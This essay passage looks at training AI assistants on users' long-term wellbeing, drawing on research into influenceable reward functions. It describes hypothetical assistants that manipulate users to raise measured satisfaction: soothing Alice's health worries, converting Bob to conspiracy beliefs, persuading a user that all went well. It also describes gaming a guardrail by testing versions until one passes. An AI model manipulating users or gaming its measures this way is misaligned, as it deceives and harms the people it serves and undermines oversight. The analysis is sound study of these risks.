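Even a perfect survey would have a deeper problem, because the assistant can influence the person who answers it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. She later asks it to ignore this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied,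 although her earlier self would have been horrified.

Planning further ahead does not reliably prevent manipulation, because it can also make manipulation worthwhile. In one simple model, Bob hates conspiracy theories but would love them if the system turned him into a believer. The system loses 100 points for the first push and gains 100 for each later one. A system that looks only one step ahead leaves him alone, while one that plans for three or more steps converts him. In another model, a recommender that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that plans further avoids it because the user would lose trust.

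The researchers compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count and found a flaw in each. The table applies five of the rules to the man who wants reassurance.

| Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| His own at each moment | The assistant soothes him, and makes him more fond of being soothed |
| His own at the end | It persuades him that everything went well |
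| His own at the start | It holds him to wishes he has outgrown |
| His own, as it would have developed without the assistant | It gives up on helping him see things better than he would have alone |
| Every version of him must prefer the assistant to nothing | It may be unable to do anything at all |

A survey that asks a user about regret after six weeks relies on his judgement at that point. An assistant could lower his regret by helping him have an honest talk, or by convincing him that nothing he did would have mattered. Factual questions, such as whether he had the talk and how often he saw his friends, would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to decide that these things are good for him.

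The examples of Alice and Bob illustrate possible outcomes but don't establish how common they are. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without having settled which of a person's selves should count, and they hope AI assistants can do the same.

### Using wellbeing only as a guardrail

A company could avoid many of these problems by measuring wellbeing without training on it. It would train the assistant as before, survey random samples of users a few weeks later, and refuse to release any version that made them worse off. This requires no credit assignment, value model or stored conversations, and it reduces the risk from Goodhart's law.

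The required sample is manageable, at about 6,300 answers in each group for a margin of 0.05 SD. This kind of guardrail would also have a fair chance of detecting a general harm like the one flattery may cause, which ratings and return visits did not reveal in the GPT-4o update.

Small losses could still add up across updates. If each update lowers wellbeing by 0.02 SD, a large enough test will usually show that the loss is within the margin, but ten updates would lower wellbeing by 0.2 SD. To detect this, the company would need to keep some users on an old version for comparison. It should also avoid testing hundreds of versions until one happens to pass, since that would turn the guardrail into a crude target.

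Laukkonen and colleagues object that safety rules in general set a minimum standard but no higher goal. A wellbeing guardrail has the same limit, because an assistant that did nobody any good would pass it. This limit matters less while companies don't know how to improve wellbeing reliably, since a measure can be good enough to reject a harmful version of an assistant long before it is good enough to use in training.

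### Letting users set the goals

The other option is to have users say what they want to achieve and judge the assistant by whether they achieve it. The man might write that he wants to find out where he stands by the end of the month. He could check this himself within weeks, and the company wouldn't have to decide what a good relationship is. Someone else could choose to be more patient, and the same assistant could help both of them.

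This is close to what Laukkonen and colleagues mean by flourishing that users define for themselves. They suggest that an assistant's memory could separate long-term projects from passing impulses and give the projects more weight. Such a goal would also give a coach a clear reason to say, "You said you wanted to know by the 30th, and this is the fourth time we've discussed her silence."

However, people don't always choose goals that are good for them, and reaching a goal can be disappointing. An assistant rewarded for completed goals could also nudge people towards easy ones, which is another case of the problem of changing preferences. The company could reduce this risk by having users write their goals before the assistant comments on them, and by using a wellbeing survey as a guardrail. Users would still choose their own direction, and the company could notice if the goals, or the help,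 were doing harm.

### What developers have reported

No developer appears to have publicly reported training a chatbot on users' wellbeing weeks after they use it. Denton and colleagues write that long-term evidence usually arrives after a model has been built and rarely influences its training. Laukkonen and colleagues say the field still needs training data that covers very long interactions.

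The closest public claim to this proposal is OpenAI's 2025 promise, still without details, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Google trained a recommender on early signs of an outcome months away, but that outcome was more frequent visits rather than wellbeing. Denton and colleagues see such systems as a warning, because platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value" and then mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back.
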